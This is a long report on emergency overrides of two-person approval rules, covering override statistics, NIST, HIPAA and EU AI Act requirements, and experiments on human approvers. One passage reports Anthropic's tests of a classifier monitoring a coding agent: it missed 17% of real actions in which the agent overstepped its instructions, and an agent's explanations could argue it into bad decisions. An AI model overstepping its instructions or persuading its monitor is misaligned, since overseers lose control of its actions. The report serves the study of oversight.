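A limit on repeated use prevents the emergency route from becoming the usual one. When a class reaches its limit, people shouldn't be shut out, but the next override could need a second person from the start, as with a missed review. This would delay action in some real emergencies, and the limit becomes a formality if a manager raises it whenever someone reaches it.

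The limit should apply to the class of action as well as to each person. Otherwise, Amir, Beth and Chen could take turns overriding. The system should also count the actions inside each override, because Amir could delete six copies during one.

The override rate needs the same attention to classes. Suppose the company's gates let 2,000 actions through in a quarter, and ten were overrides:

$$\frac{10}{2000} = 0.5\%$$

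This looks excellent. But suppose all ten were deletions of database backups, and only 12 such deletions went ahead:

$$\frac{10}{12} = 83\%$$

The two-person rule decided two of the 12 most dangerous actions, but the average didn't show this because it also included 1,988 routine ones. A company could even halve its overall override rate by requiring approval for another 2,000 harmless actions. The override rate is therefore defined for one class of action. Each class also has to be narrow, because one as broad as "database operations" could combine routine and dangerous actions in the same way.

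In a class with few actions, the rate jumps around, and counting overrides works better. Suppose the company gets about 14 urgent deletion requests a month under a two-of-three rule. On the earlier assumptions, the approvers can't be reached in time for 21.6% of them, so about three overrides a month are to be expected. If emergencies happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of eight or more is

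$$P(X \ge 8) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{7} \frac{3^i e^{-3}}{i!} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2%. Eight overrides should prompt an inquiry. They don't prove misuse, and the 1.2% isn't the probability that the engineers acted properly. One long outage could cause eight overrides in a night, because those emergencies aren't independent. The inquiry should start by checking for a shared cause.

An alarm set at eight would go off by chance about once every seven years for one class like this, and about once every four months across 20 similar classes.

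The alarm is also fairly weak. If the true average doubled to six overrides a month, only 26% of months would reach eight. Counting over three months helps. With nine overrides expected per quarter, 1.1% of quarters would reach 17 by chance, and 62% would if the rate doubled. Checking each month separately would catch the doubling in 59% of quarters, but with about three times as many false alarms. The company can use the monthly count to catch sudden changes and the quarterly count to catch slower ones.

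The expected number should come from the roster and the paging logs. If the company uses last year's average instead, a slow increase will raise the expected number too, and the alarm won't go off.

A very low count is also worth checking. With three overrides expected each month, a quarter with none would happen by chance about once in 8,000 quarters. The approvers may have become easier to reach, but engineers may instead be sharing passwords, or the log may be listing overrides as approvals.

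### When the same reason keeps coming back

An override is for situations that nobody foresaw when writing the normal rules. Once the same reason has come up several times, the company can expect it to come up again and should decide how to handle it. A simple rule is that the third override for the same reason within six months must lead to one of three decisions.

The company can change the approval rule. Suppose four of the ten backup deletions involved copies that a newer, tested copy had already replaced. The company could let one engineer approve such deletions after a program has checked that the newer copy works. These deletions would then count as approved under a rule the company chose openly.

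If five overrides happened because everyone on the roster was asleep, the company needs to change its staffing by adding an approver in another time zone or a paid night rota. Reminding Amir to use the override less would not fix the gap in coverage.

Alternatively, the company can refuse. If one engineer used the override because waiting was tedious, and others start doing the same, the company should state that tedium is not an emergency and reject later overrides that give that reason.

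The GitLab proposal describes a recurring problem for teams that collect changes on a release branch before merging them into the main version. By then, most of the team has usually worked on the release, so few people can approve it without approving their own work. The proposal lets a company waive approval for merges from branches with names such as "release/*", and GitLab's current documentation includes this option. The waiver avoids repeated emergency bypasses, and GitLab logs each use. But it is only sound if other people reviewed the changes before they entered the release branch and the company restricts who can create branches with matching names. Otherwise, the company has replaced frequent overrides with a permanent way to merge unreviewed changes. Bringing in an approver from another team would be slower but would keep the approval requirement.

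The rule works only if the reasons recorded for overrides are accurate. If Amir picks "approvers unavailable" from a menu every time, ten different problems will look like one. The reviewers should assign the reason after checking the evidence, and keep Amir's own explanation next to it.

### Friction in a real emergency

All these safeguards may make Amir hesitate when he ought to act. If he expects that an alert will wake two colleagues and that he will face a review and perhaps an argument with his manager, he may let the disk fill up. Or he may borrow Beth's password, which would leave a false approval in the log.

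An override should be easy to activate, but repeated use should have consequences. At 3:15 Amir needs only his hardware key, an incident number and a sentence or two. Other people do most of the work later. The first override in good faith has no penalty. A second for the same reason leads to a closer look at the cause, and a third forces the company to change something.

This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because Amir knows about the review before he starts. Repeated overrides may also not be his fault. If the disk fills up on three nights in a row while he is on call, he needs three overrides, and the third may be as urgent as the first. The system should record them separately but count them as one incident toward the limit. The manager who can buy a bigger disk or add an approver should bear the consequences of repeated overrides more than the engineer who happens to be awake.

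The company should review requests that expired as well as overrides people used, because the used ones can show where an override was unnecessary but not where people were too reluctant to try one. If the disk filled up while a deletion request was waiting and nobody tried the override, the reviewers should ask the on-call engineer why.

### Actions no override may reach

If Beth discovers at nine in the morning that copy A was the only sound backup, reviewers can establish who deleted it, when and why, but they can't bring it back. Reviewers can undo a reversible action or discourage the next bad override, but protection against permanent damage has to be in place before the action runs.

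Some actions should therefore be outside the override's reach altogether. For the database company, the list could be short:

- deleting the last backup that has passed a restore test;
- changing or deleting the override log;
- changing the roster, the quorum or the list of people who may use the override;
- switching off the alerts.

The first entry prevents an irreparable loss. The others stop someone from using an override to hide that same override or to make later overrides unnecessary. Every entry still needs a normal quorum, however long that takes.

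The drawback is that the company will have to wait even if one of these actions is someday the right thing to do. It should accept the downtime in writing beforehand, so that Amir doesn't have to defend it alone.

A list like this offers little protection if one administrator can edit it or turn off the software that enforces it. GitHub, for instance, lets administrators temporarily disable a set of rules to troubleshoot it, and no one needs to bypass the rules while they are off. Logging such a change helps reviewers later but doesn't stop the deletion. For the backup, the company could use storage that rejects all deletions before a fixed date, whoever requests them, and give people outside the database team the power to shorten that period.

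## What laws, standards and AI developers require

Laws, standards and company policies don't show whether an organisation follows them or whether following them helps. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes tests that range from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. At the database company, a checklist could confirm that every deletion has two approvers on record, but only test requests would show whether those approvers catch bad deletions.

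### NIST's controls for approval and override

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security measures, which it calls controls. An organisation selects the ones it needs, or a law or contract selects them for it. Two controls in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, better known as SP 800-53, cover the two halves of this subject. AC-3(2) requires dual authorization, and AC-3(10) requires an audited override. Both contain blanks for the organisation to complete. The database company might complete them like this:

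- **AC-3(2):** Enforce dual authorization for deletions of database backups.
- **AC-3(10):** Employ an audited override of automated access control when an open incident threatens the live database and no second approver has answered for ten minutes. Only the on-call database engineer may use it.

Dual authorization, or two-person control, is a quorum of two authorised people. NIST presents it as protection against insiders and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. A roster of three limits rotation because it allows only three pairs, while a roster of five allows ten.

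AC-3(2) does not exclude the initiator from being one of the two approvers. If Dana has the authority to delete backups, she and Amir could both approve her request, although only Amir would be checking someone else's. A company that wants two independent approvers has to add that condition itself.

NIST also asks organisations to consider the risk of dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. *AC 3(2)*, the security company Tenable's copy of what appears to be an earlier edition, states outright that organisations do not require dual authorization in such cases. Under the older wording, the two-person rule did not apply in these emergencies, so there was no override to count. The current wording lets a company keep the rule and build an override for it.

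AC-3(10) has also changed. The older version, in CSF Tools' *AC-3*, has a blank for the conditions of an override, and the current version adds one for the people who may use it. NIST's examples of suitable conditions are a threat to human life and an event that threatens the organisation's critical work.

This still leaves a lot of room for silent substitution. NIST advises organisations to keep the conditions narrow, but each organisation writes its own and could include "when approval takes more than ten minutes". AC-3(10) also sets no limit on how often people may use the override. The company could satisfy the control with an override rate of 75% if it logged every override. A separate control, AU-6, covers log review, and NIST lists it as related.

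Controls can also interfere with each other. If logging fails, one of NIST's options is to shut the system down, which could block Amir's override when he needs it. Another is to use a backup method of logging, which avoids the problem.

NIST's names for emergency accounts differ from everyday usage. In SP 800-53, an emergency account is one that an organisation sets up during a crisis, and it may skip the usual authorization to save time. A login kept in a company safe is an "account of last resort", a permanent account for events such as a network failure. NIST exempts accounts of last resort from automatic removal dates so that they remain available in an outage.

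### The emergency procedure in HIPAA

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to health-care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle their data. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires them to set up procedures for getting the electronic health information they need in an emergency, and to use those procedures when necessary.

The duty is to make sure staff can get the information. It doesn't require a second person, a typed reason or an alert, and the section doesn't define "emergency". A hospital could need an emergency access procedure when a doctor can't open a restricted chart or when the whole record system is down. A break-the-glass button helps only in the first case, while a printed copy of essential records would help in both.

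Other parts of the section cover some of what the emergency procedure lacks. Each user must have a unique name or number, and the organisation must have a way to record and examine activity in its systems. These duties still apply during an emergency. But the duty to examine activity does not require a review of each override, and a hospital could presumably meet it by checking a sample of all accesses.

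The rule also covers reading information, not taking irreversible actions. Even if the company's database held patient records, the emergency procedure would help a doctor see them but would not affect whether Amir may delete a backup on his own.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a quorum for a narrow purpose, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera with a database of wanted or banned people. Under *Article 14*, paragraph 5, nobody using such a system may act on a match until at least two natural persons have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must be competent, trained and authorised to do so.

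This rule does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments now in force, postponed it from 2 August 2026. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For most systems already in use by then, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private stadium that installs face recognition in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never need the second person. There is also no record yet of how well the rule works.

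An AI reviewer can't be one of the two people who must confirm a result, because a "natural person" is a human being. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, allows the two people to come from the same organisation or different ones, and to include whoever is operating the system. A guard who runs a search and believes the result can therefore supply one of the two confirmations, so the rule doesn't require both confirmers to be distinct from the operator.

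Suppose, for illustration, that a careful checker rejects 80% of false matches. Two such checkers, judging independently, would let 4% through. If the guard who ran the search always confirms his own result, only his colleague's check can catch a false match, and 20% would get through.

The paragraph also doesn't give either checker a veto. If one person rejects a match, the stadium could ask a third person, and two confirmations out of three would satisfy the wording. With three careful checkers, about 10% of false matches would pass, compared with 4% when there are only two and both must confirm.

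The word "separately" presumably rules out one person clicking twice, or two people giving a single joint answer. It is less clear whether the second person may see the first one's verdict. Recital 73 suggests that, to avoid unnecessary delay, it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically. But if one person just agrees with the other, two log entries can come from one person's judgment, so the first answer should stay hidden from the second person, as at an approval gate. Both people also need the original images, not only the software's similarity score.

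Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm the identification, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the action that follows, so action binding would need a further rule. Once the two people agree that the man at the gate is on the banned list, the guard may turn him away, search him or call the police. In the database example, Amir and Beth would confirm that copy A is a spare, and the agent would then decide what to do with it.

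The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to be able to log at least the period of use, the reference database, the input that led to the match and who took part in the verification. This minimum doesn't include each person's verdict or when they gave it, so the log wouldn't show that someone confirmed a match in two seconds, or that one person rejected it and the stadium then asked someone else.

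### Who decides that the exception holds

The two-person requirement does not cover systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". Lawmakers have to make that judgment in advance, and until they do, the police need two people. An officer on duty can't waive the second check to save time. Article 14(5) doesn't specify how explicit the law must be. A statute that names the two-person check would clearly be enough, but a police force might argue that a general legal principle of proportionality is also enough.

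The exception in Article 14(5) differs from break-glass access because it needs no emergency. Once a national law exempts border checks, a single officer can act on a match even when colleagues are available to verify it. In that respect it resembles GitHub's exemptions, which skip a rule without recording a bypass. Article 14(5) doesn't require anyone to count or review identifications made under the exception.

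There is a reasonable case for treating these authorities differently, because a border post may handle far more matches than a stadium, and a delay may let a dangerous person leave. But Recital 73 justifies the two-person rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match, which are likely to be worst when the person acting on the match can arrest or deport someone. A national law could meet both concerns with a narrower exception that lets one officer act when a second can't be reached in time, but requires a record and has someone else check the match afterwards.

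The same Act already has a similar emergency route for police use of live face recognition in public places. *Article 5* requires prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority for each use, but in a justified case of urgency police may start without it, provided they request it without undue delay. The European Commission's *Recital 35* limits this to situations where getting authorisation first is "effectively and objectively impossible". This part of the Act has applied since February 2025. Even if a judge later grants authorisation, the police log should still show that the search began without it, for the same reason that a reviewed override should never become an approval.

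The Act also uses "override" differently, in Article 14, to mean that a person overrules the AI system's output. Anyone who reports "overrides" under the Act should make clear whether a person rejected a match or skipped a check.

### What AI developers say about their own rules

AI developers have a strong reason to want quorums of their own, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that result from training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues statements from AI companies' documents, quotes Anthropic as calling for "multi-party authorization and mandatory code review" under the heading of access control for model weights. This second-hand quotation is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own document would be.

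"Multi-party authorization" is also a vague term. It could mean that two people besides the requester must agree, or that the requester needs approval from only one colleague. It doesn't specify who may grant an exception in an emergency, or whether anyone outside the company would learn of the exception.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the risks of increasingly capable models. Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request external review of the company's Risk Reports and approve or reject its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

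As in a good after-the-fact review, the company under review doesn't have the last word on who reviews it. But the reviewers examine a report about risks, not a particular override. If an engineer gained access to weights without a second approval, the reviewers would probably learn of it only if Anthropic mentioned it or they thought to ask. Similarly, the public list of revisions lets outsiders see when Anthropic changes a rule, but not how often people make exceptions to an unchanged rule.

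The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind may differ from Anthropic's policy. Google says nobody can access its most security-critical services alone, even in an emergency, but that statement describes its infrastructure in general and doesn't establish how Google DeepMind protects model weights. A fair comparison would need the same details from every developer: how many people must approve access, whether the requester counts as one of them, who can waive the rule, and how many waivers there were in the past year. The number of waivers would be the most useful detail, because two developers could have the same written rule while one waives it twice a year and the other two hundred times.

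### Amazon's runbooks for failed agents

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses "break-glass" for emergencies in which an AI agent has failed or is behaving unexpectedly. *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* describes runbooks, which are written instructions for the people who have to take over from the agent. It does not cover waiving an approval.

A runbook should contain the steps for doing the agent's work by hand, the credentials needed, the people to call, the expected duration and the conditions for handing work back to the agent. AWS recommends setting exact triggers for stepping in, so that nobody loses time debating whether to do so. Its examples are an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes and a complete outage of the agent infrastructure for five minutes. It also recommends keeping offline copies of the runbook, talking through the procedure every quarter,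 and carrying it out twice a year in a test environment.

Much of this would also improve an approval override. "No second approver has answered for ten minutes" is a better trigger than "urgent", and a condition for returning to normal keeps the override from lasting longer than necessary.

But a takeover can also bypass the approval gate by accident. Suppose the agent crashes at 3 a.m. while the disk is filling, and Amir follows the runbook and deletes copy A himself. If the gate checks only the agent's requests, it won't check Amir's command. The log will then show neither a missing approval nor an override, even though one person deleted a backup that two people should have had to approve deleting. The company can prevent this by placing the gate in front of the backup storage, so that it checks every deletion, whether a person or a program requests it.

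### The requirements side by side

Each row of the table covers only what one text requires or recommends. An organisation that adopts several of these texts, or adds its own rules, may have more protection than any single row describes.

| Text | Distinct people | Emergency route | Record | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AC-3(2) | Two authorised individuals, who may include the initiator | None, but organisations should consider urgent safety needs | Not in this control | Not in this control |
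| NIST, AC-3(10) | Not required | Yes, under conditions the organisation sets | Yes | Only through the related control AU-6 |
| HIPAA Security Rule, § 164.312 | Not required | Yes, for obtaining health information | Yes, for system activity in general | General examination of activity, not of each emergency |
| AI Act, Article 14(5), with Article 12 | Two people, who may include the operator | None, but law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum uses | Names of the people who verified the match | Not required |
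| AI Act, Article 5, live face recognition by police | A court or independent authority must authorise the use | Yes, in justified urgency | Registration in an EU database, which may follow an urgent start | Yes, because the police must still request authorisation |
| AWS runbook guidance (advice only) | Not required, though several people should know the procedure | Yes, for taking over from a failed agent | None specified | None for each use, though drills should lead to revisions |

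## Experiments on whether approvers check what they approve

A log can show that Amir and Beth both approved the deletion of copy A, but not whether either of them looked at it first. Researchers study this by planting a bad request or a fault and counting how many people notice.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The 13.6% refusal rate behind the earlier calculations comes from such a test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study of Claude Code, its programming agent. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

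Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused. Anthropic also ran the same commands past a classifier, a model that reads each command and blocks those it judges dangerous. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it let through. If their judgments had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The testers alone stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, the classifier alone stops 89.0%, and the two together stop 89.6%. These results support letting an AI reviewer block a deletion but not approve one. They also cast doubt on any plan that relies on a person to catch what the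 software missed.

These numbers call for caution, partly because Anthropic published them to justify making the classifier the default in place of permission prompts. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands during the study, and a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the agent and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. People know what they have agreed to, so a test that uses obviously dangerous commands may favour the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live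 systems themselves.

The testers also faced no consequences for their decisions. Some may have approved destructive commands because they thought little could be destroyed in a test environment, which would lower the refusal rate. Others may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Each tester approved alone, so the study didn't measure what a second approver would add. It also didn't test decisions made under pressure, such as when a disk is filling up overnight.

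Other tasks give very different rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants in one condition refused about 60% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can approve clearly dangerous commands most of the time, but weak evidence of how often Amir would.

### Habituation

The testers' refusal rate fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

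Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, whether people had got used to the prompts or were tired. The mix of testers might too, because someone who approves everything without reading gets through more prompts than someone who stops to think, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. The people who had seen 50 prompts may have been careless from the start.

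Repetition doesn't always make people check less. In an experiment with a simulated chemical plant (described below), people who worked alone had 144 chances to check an automated system in about 48 minutes. The system never made a mistake, yet they checked slightly more towards the end than at the beginning. This may be because checking was part of their stated job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone who is trying to do something else.

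If Amir sees a deletion request once a month, he is closer to the start of a session than the end, so 17% is the more relevant figure. But he may also click through sixty routine prompts a day from his own programming agent, and that habit could carry over to a deletion request that looks the same. The study didn't test this, but giving deletion requests their own screen would take the company little effort.

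### Relying on the other person

Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for what Sagan called shirking. The opposite can also happen, since people often do familiar tasks better when others are present.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. In it, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and the other 96 in crews of two. An automated aid alerted them when a gauge needed attention or when it was time to report the aircraft's position. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted.

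On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka found no significant difference between crews and individuals on either measure, but the report doesn't give separate averages for the two groups. By a rough calculation, two people who each missed 31% of events independently would both miss only about 9.5%, or 0.6 events in six. With 48 crews, 48 individuals and the spread of scores that Skitka reports, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large, but it could easily have failed to detect one half that size.

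The two crew members also had different jobs. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot was supposed to watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems. The co-pilot was somewhat like Beth when she approves a request on her phone while doing something else.

A 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and others is less informative, though later researchers cite it as another case where teams did no better than individuals. It is probably the NASA simulation with professional pilots that Skitka mentions in her report, which she says included only two-person crews and no comparable group of solo pilots. If so, it shows that trained crews make these errors, but not whether they make fewer than a solo pilot would.

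In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured the checking itself. Error counts don't show whether each person tried less hard. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automated system reported the state of a reaction chamber and what it would do next. Participants could verify each report by opening two readings, a task similar to reviewing an action at an approval gate. Some believed that they alone were responsible. The others were told that a crewmate at the next desk was checking the same reports and that only the team's result would count. A partition separated the desks, and the researchers told participants not to talk.

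People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, and people with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. If a report counts as checked when either partner checked it, the pairs covered 125. The researchers couldn't distinguish the gap between 125 and 112 from chance. The benefit may be real, but 13 more reports would be a modest gain from adding a second person.

That experiment measured effort, because the automated system never failed. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. Participants who had a partner and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together found no more than one person did. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and having a second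 person helped. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had found a similar pattern in how often people checked.

The effect of a 25% drop in each reviewer's catch rate depends on how many dangerous requests a reviewer catches when working alone. If a lone reviewer catches 95%, each catches 71% with a partner, and together they catch about 92%, which is worse than one person alone. If a lone reviewer catches only 13.6%, each catches 10.2% with a partner, and together they catch 19.4%. At this lower rate, loafing on this scale would remove about half of what Beth adds. To reach the earlier break-even point, each reviewer's catch rate would have to fall by nearly half, and none of these experiments with a human partner found that large a drop in individual checking.

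### Double checks by nurses

Nurses know the harm a wrong dose can do, so they have more reason to check carefully than students reading gauges in a simulator. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) gave pairs of nurses from emergency and intensive care departments a simulated case with planted medication errors. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check detected the errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single-check. Double-checking looks much better, but only nine pairs succeeded in total, and two thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the errors.

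In a larger trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) ran 41 two-hour simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair of nurses worked under two conditions in random order. In one, a single nurse checked each medicine, and in the other, both nurses checked it separately. Across 640 chances to spot an error, single checks caught 66.3% of errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%.

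The table compares these results and those from the chemical plant with what two fully independent people would achieve if each did as well as a person working alone. The last column is calculated as $1-(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the rate in the first column of figures.

| Experiment | One person | Two people | Two independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek and colleagues, reports fully checked | 78.0% | 86.8% | 95.1% |
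| Westbrook and colleagues, all nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Nurses with at least five years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Nurses with less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Across all the nurses, the second check produced about half the gain that an independent check would have. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.49 between two reviewers' verdicts, as defined earlier, which is almost exactly the "high dependence" level in the nuclear industry's handbook, though the match is partly luck. The figure combines the effect of reduced effort with that of errors that are hard for everybody to see, and it comes from checks on medicines, not databases. Still, until the company has measured its own correlation, 0.5 is a better-supported starting value than 0.

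Pairs of experienced nurses came close to the detection rate expected from two independent checks. Early-career nurses did no better in pairs than alone, and the drop from 73.0% to 67.0% is small enough to be chance. They caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they checked first and knew a colleague would follow, perhaps because they were less careful when someone else would also check. If engineers behave the same way, adding a junior colleague to the roster mainly to fill a quorum could catch fewer errors than expected.

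Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, uses the trial to argue that hospitals should stop requiring double checks. She writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. That figure appears to describe each nurse's individual performance, because the pairs' combined detection rate went up. Her argument about time is stronger. Independent checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and the nurses overwhelmingly said that they couldn't do them properly on a busy ward. A company that deletes 50 backups a year can spare an extra five minutes for each deletion, except perhaps when a disk is filling up.

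Reviews of older research are less favorable to two-person checks. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found nine studies outside health care, in aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search, none of which showed two people detecting more errors than one. These results don't prove that there is no difference, and the two aviation studies may well be the crew experiments already described. In hospitals, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, judged the evidence insufficient, partly because most comparisons hadn't defined independent checking or examined whether staff followed it.

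### Whether Beth should see Amir's answer

If Beth sees "approved by Amir" before she reads the request, she may start from his conclusion and look for reasons to agree. This is anchoring, which differs from loafing because it can mislead Beth even when she works hard.

The most direct evidence against having approvers check together is *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People were also more accurate at matching one piece of information against another than at analysing information. A deletion request needs both kinds of checking. Amir and Beth can confirm by matching that the request names copy A, but they are more likely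 to make a mistake when working out whether copy A is the only sound backup, which takes analysis.

People may defer to a machine's check as well. The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society publication, describes an experiment in which Cymek and colleagues asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. According to Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023), those who worked with a robot found an average of 3.3 defects across the five occasions compared, about a fifth fewer than the 4.2 found by those who worked alone. This is a reason not to show Beth an AI reviewer's green tick before she has made up her mind.

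Neither experiment isolates anchoring. To isolate it, researchers would have to show the first person's verdict to some second checkers and hide it from others, with everything else the same. The rail pairs talked together, which also changes who looks at what and how much effort each person makes. Hiding the verdict does not prevent loafing, since the participants in the chemical plant couldn't see what their partners were doing and still checked less.

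There is a decent case for telling later approvers more. Kämmer (2023), in *Collaboration during the diagnostic decision making process*, notes that teams can attend to more information than individuals, remember more of it and draw on more knowledge, and that pairs and larger groups have outperformed individuals at medical diagnosis. Kämmer also lists dangers, including loafing, a biased search for information and groupthink. Suppose Amir knows that copy B failed its restore test on Tuesday. If the gate hides both his answer and this knowledge from Beth, she may approve deleting copy A because she thinks copy B is fine. Schrock's advice to show later approvers the earlier decisions under important ordered policies has this kind of benefit.

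The company can get most of both by separating facts from verdicts:

1. The gate contacts all the approvers at the same moment, so that Beth can't infer from the timing that Amir has already said yes.
2. Any approver can attach a fact with its source, such as the failed restore test. The others see it at once, without a name or an answer beside it.
3. Each approver records an answer.
4. When there are two approvals, the gate shows both people the answers and comments, then waits one minute before the deletion runs. Either of them can still change an approval to a refusal.

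Only changes towards refusal count in the last step, because otherwise the discussion could wear down the one person who had noticed the problem. One weakness is that somebody inclined to approve will tend to attach facts that favour approval, so it matters where the facts come from. The scheme also adds a minute to every deletion, which should be acceptable if the company is prepared to wait fifteen minutes for a quorum.

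### Getting people to look

A banner reading "please review carefully" above the deletion request will probably do very little to make approvers more careful. In the flight simulator experiment, showing half the participants the word "Verify" with every automated instruction made no detectable difference, and neither did training that told participants they must verify everything. Training that explained the errors people make with automated aids and how to avoid them worked better. Participants who received it obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but it didn't help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce.

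Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. In Cymek's experiments, by contrast, expecting individual feedback restored people's performance. The results may differ because a count of missed failures is more specific than a general duty to justify oneself.

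Signed approvals record who approved what, but a signature in a log is closer to the vague kind of accountability. The company could give approvers real feedback through the harmless test requests suggested earlier. Everyone would know in advance that there would be tests, and each approver would learn privately how many he had caught. A joint score for Amir and Beth would be a mistake, because participants in the chemical plant experiment who had a partner and expected only a team result checked about a quarter less than people working alone.

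The text around the request may matter too. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and found that including this material made the classifier worse at detecting overstepping. The same may not hold for people, but it would be easy to test by showing some approvers the bare command and target first, with the agent's case for the deletion behind a button, and showing others everything at once. In both versions Amir would need readings from the monitoring system, because the command alone doesn't show whether copy A is the last good backup.

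### Larger quorums and easier overrides

None of these experiments compares two approvers with three or five. Skitka cites an older experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. That suggests loafing can be severe in a group of three, but it doesn't show whether loafing gets worse between the second person and the third, which a company needs to know when it sets $k$.

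On the earlier assumptions, two independent reviewers who must both approve stop 25.4% of dangerous requests, and three stop 35.5%. If each team saw one dangerous request, an experiment would need about 320 teams of each size, or 1,600 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Loafing would shrink the difference, so the experiment would need more teams. It would need fewer if each team saw several dangerous requests, but people who have caught one start looking for the next.

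None of the experiments lets people override the approval process in an emergency either, so none measures how the ease of an override affects its use. In a test, waiting would have to cause harm, such as a simulated disk filling while approvers fail to answer, and the requests would have to include both real emergencies and cases where approval is merely slow. Researchers could then vary the effort an override takes, from a single click to a process that requires a hardware key, an incident number and a call to a duty manager. They would have to count both the overrides used when there was no emergency and the disks that filled because nobody dared to use an override.

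## Hospital records of overrides and double checks

Hospitals have the longest record of overrides, because clinicians often need a patient's file before anyone can give them permission to open it. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, notes that hospital systems allow access when authorization is unclear, while most safety-critical systems refuse it. Hospitals let staff override the access rules and log each override, so the logs show how people use an emergency route in real work, which the experiments couldn't show.

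Opening a patient's file normally rarely involves a second person. A program checks whether the user's role and department entitle them to the file, and opens it if they do. Amir's override differs from one in these systems because it bypasses a colleague rather than a rule. Overrides on medicine cabinets are closer to his case because they skip a pharmacist's review.

### Overrides in Norwegian hospitals

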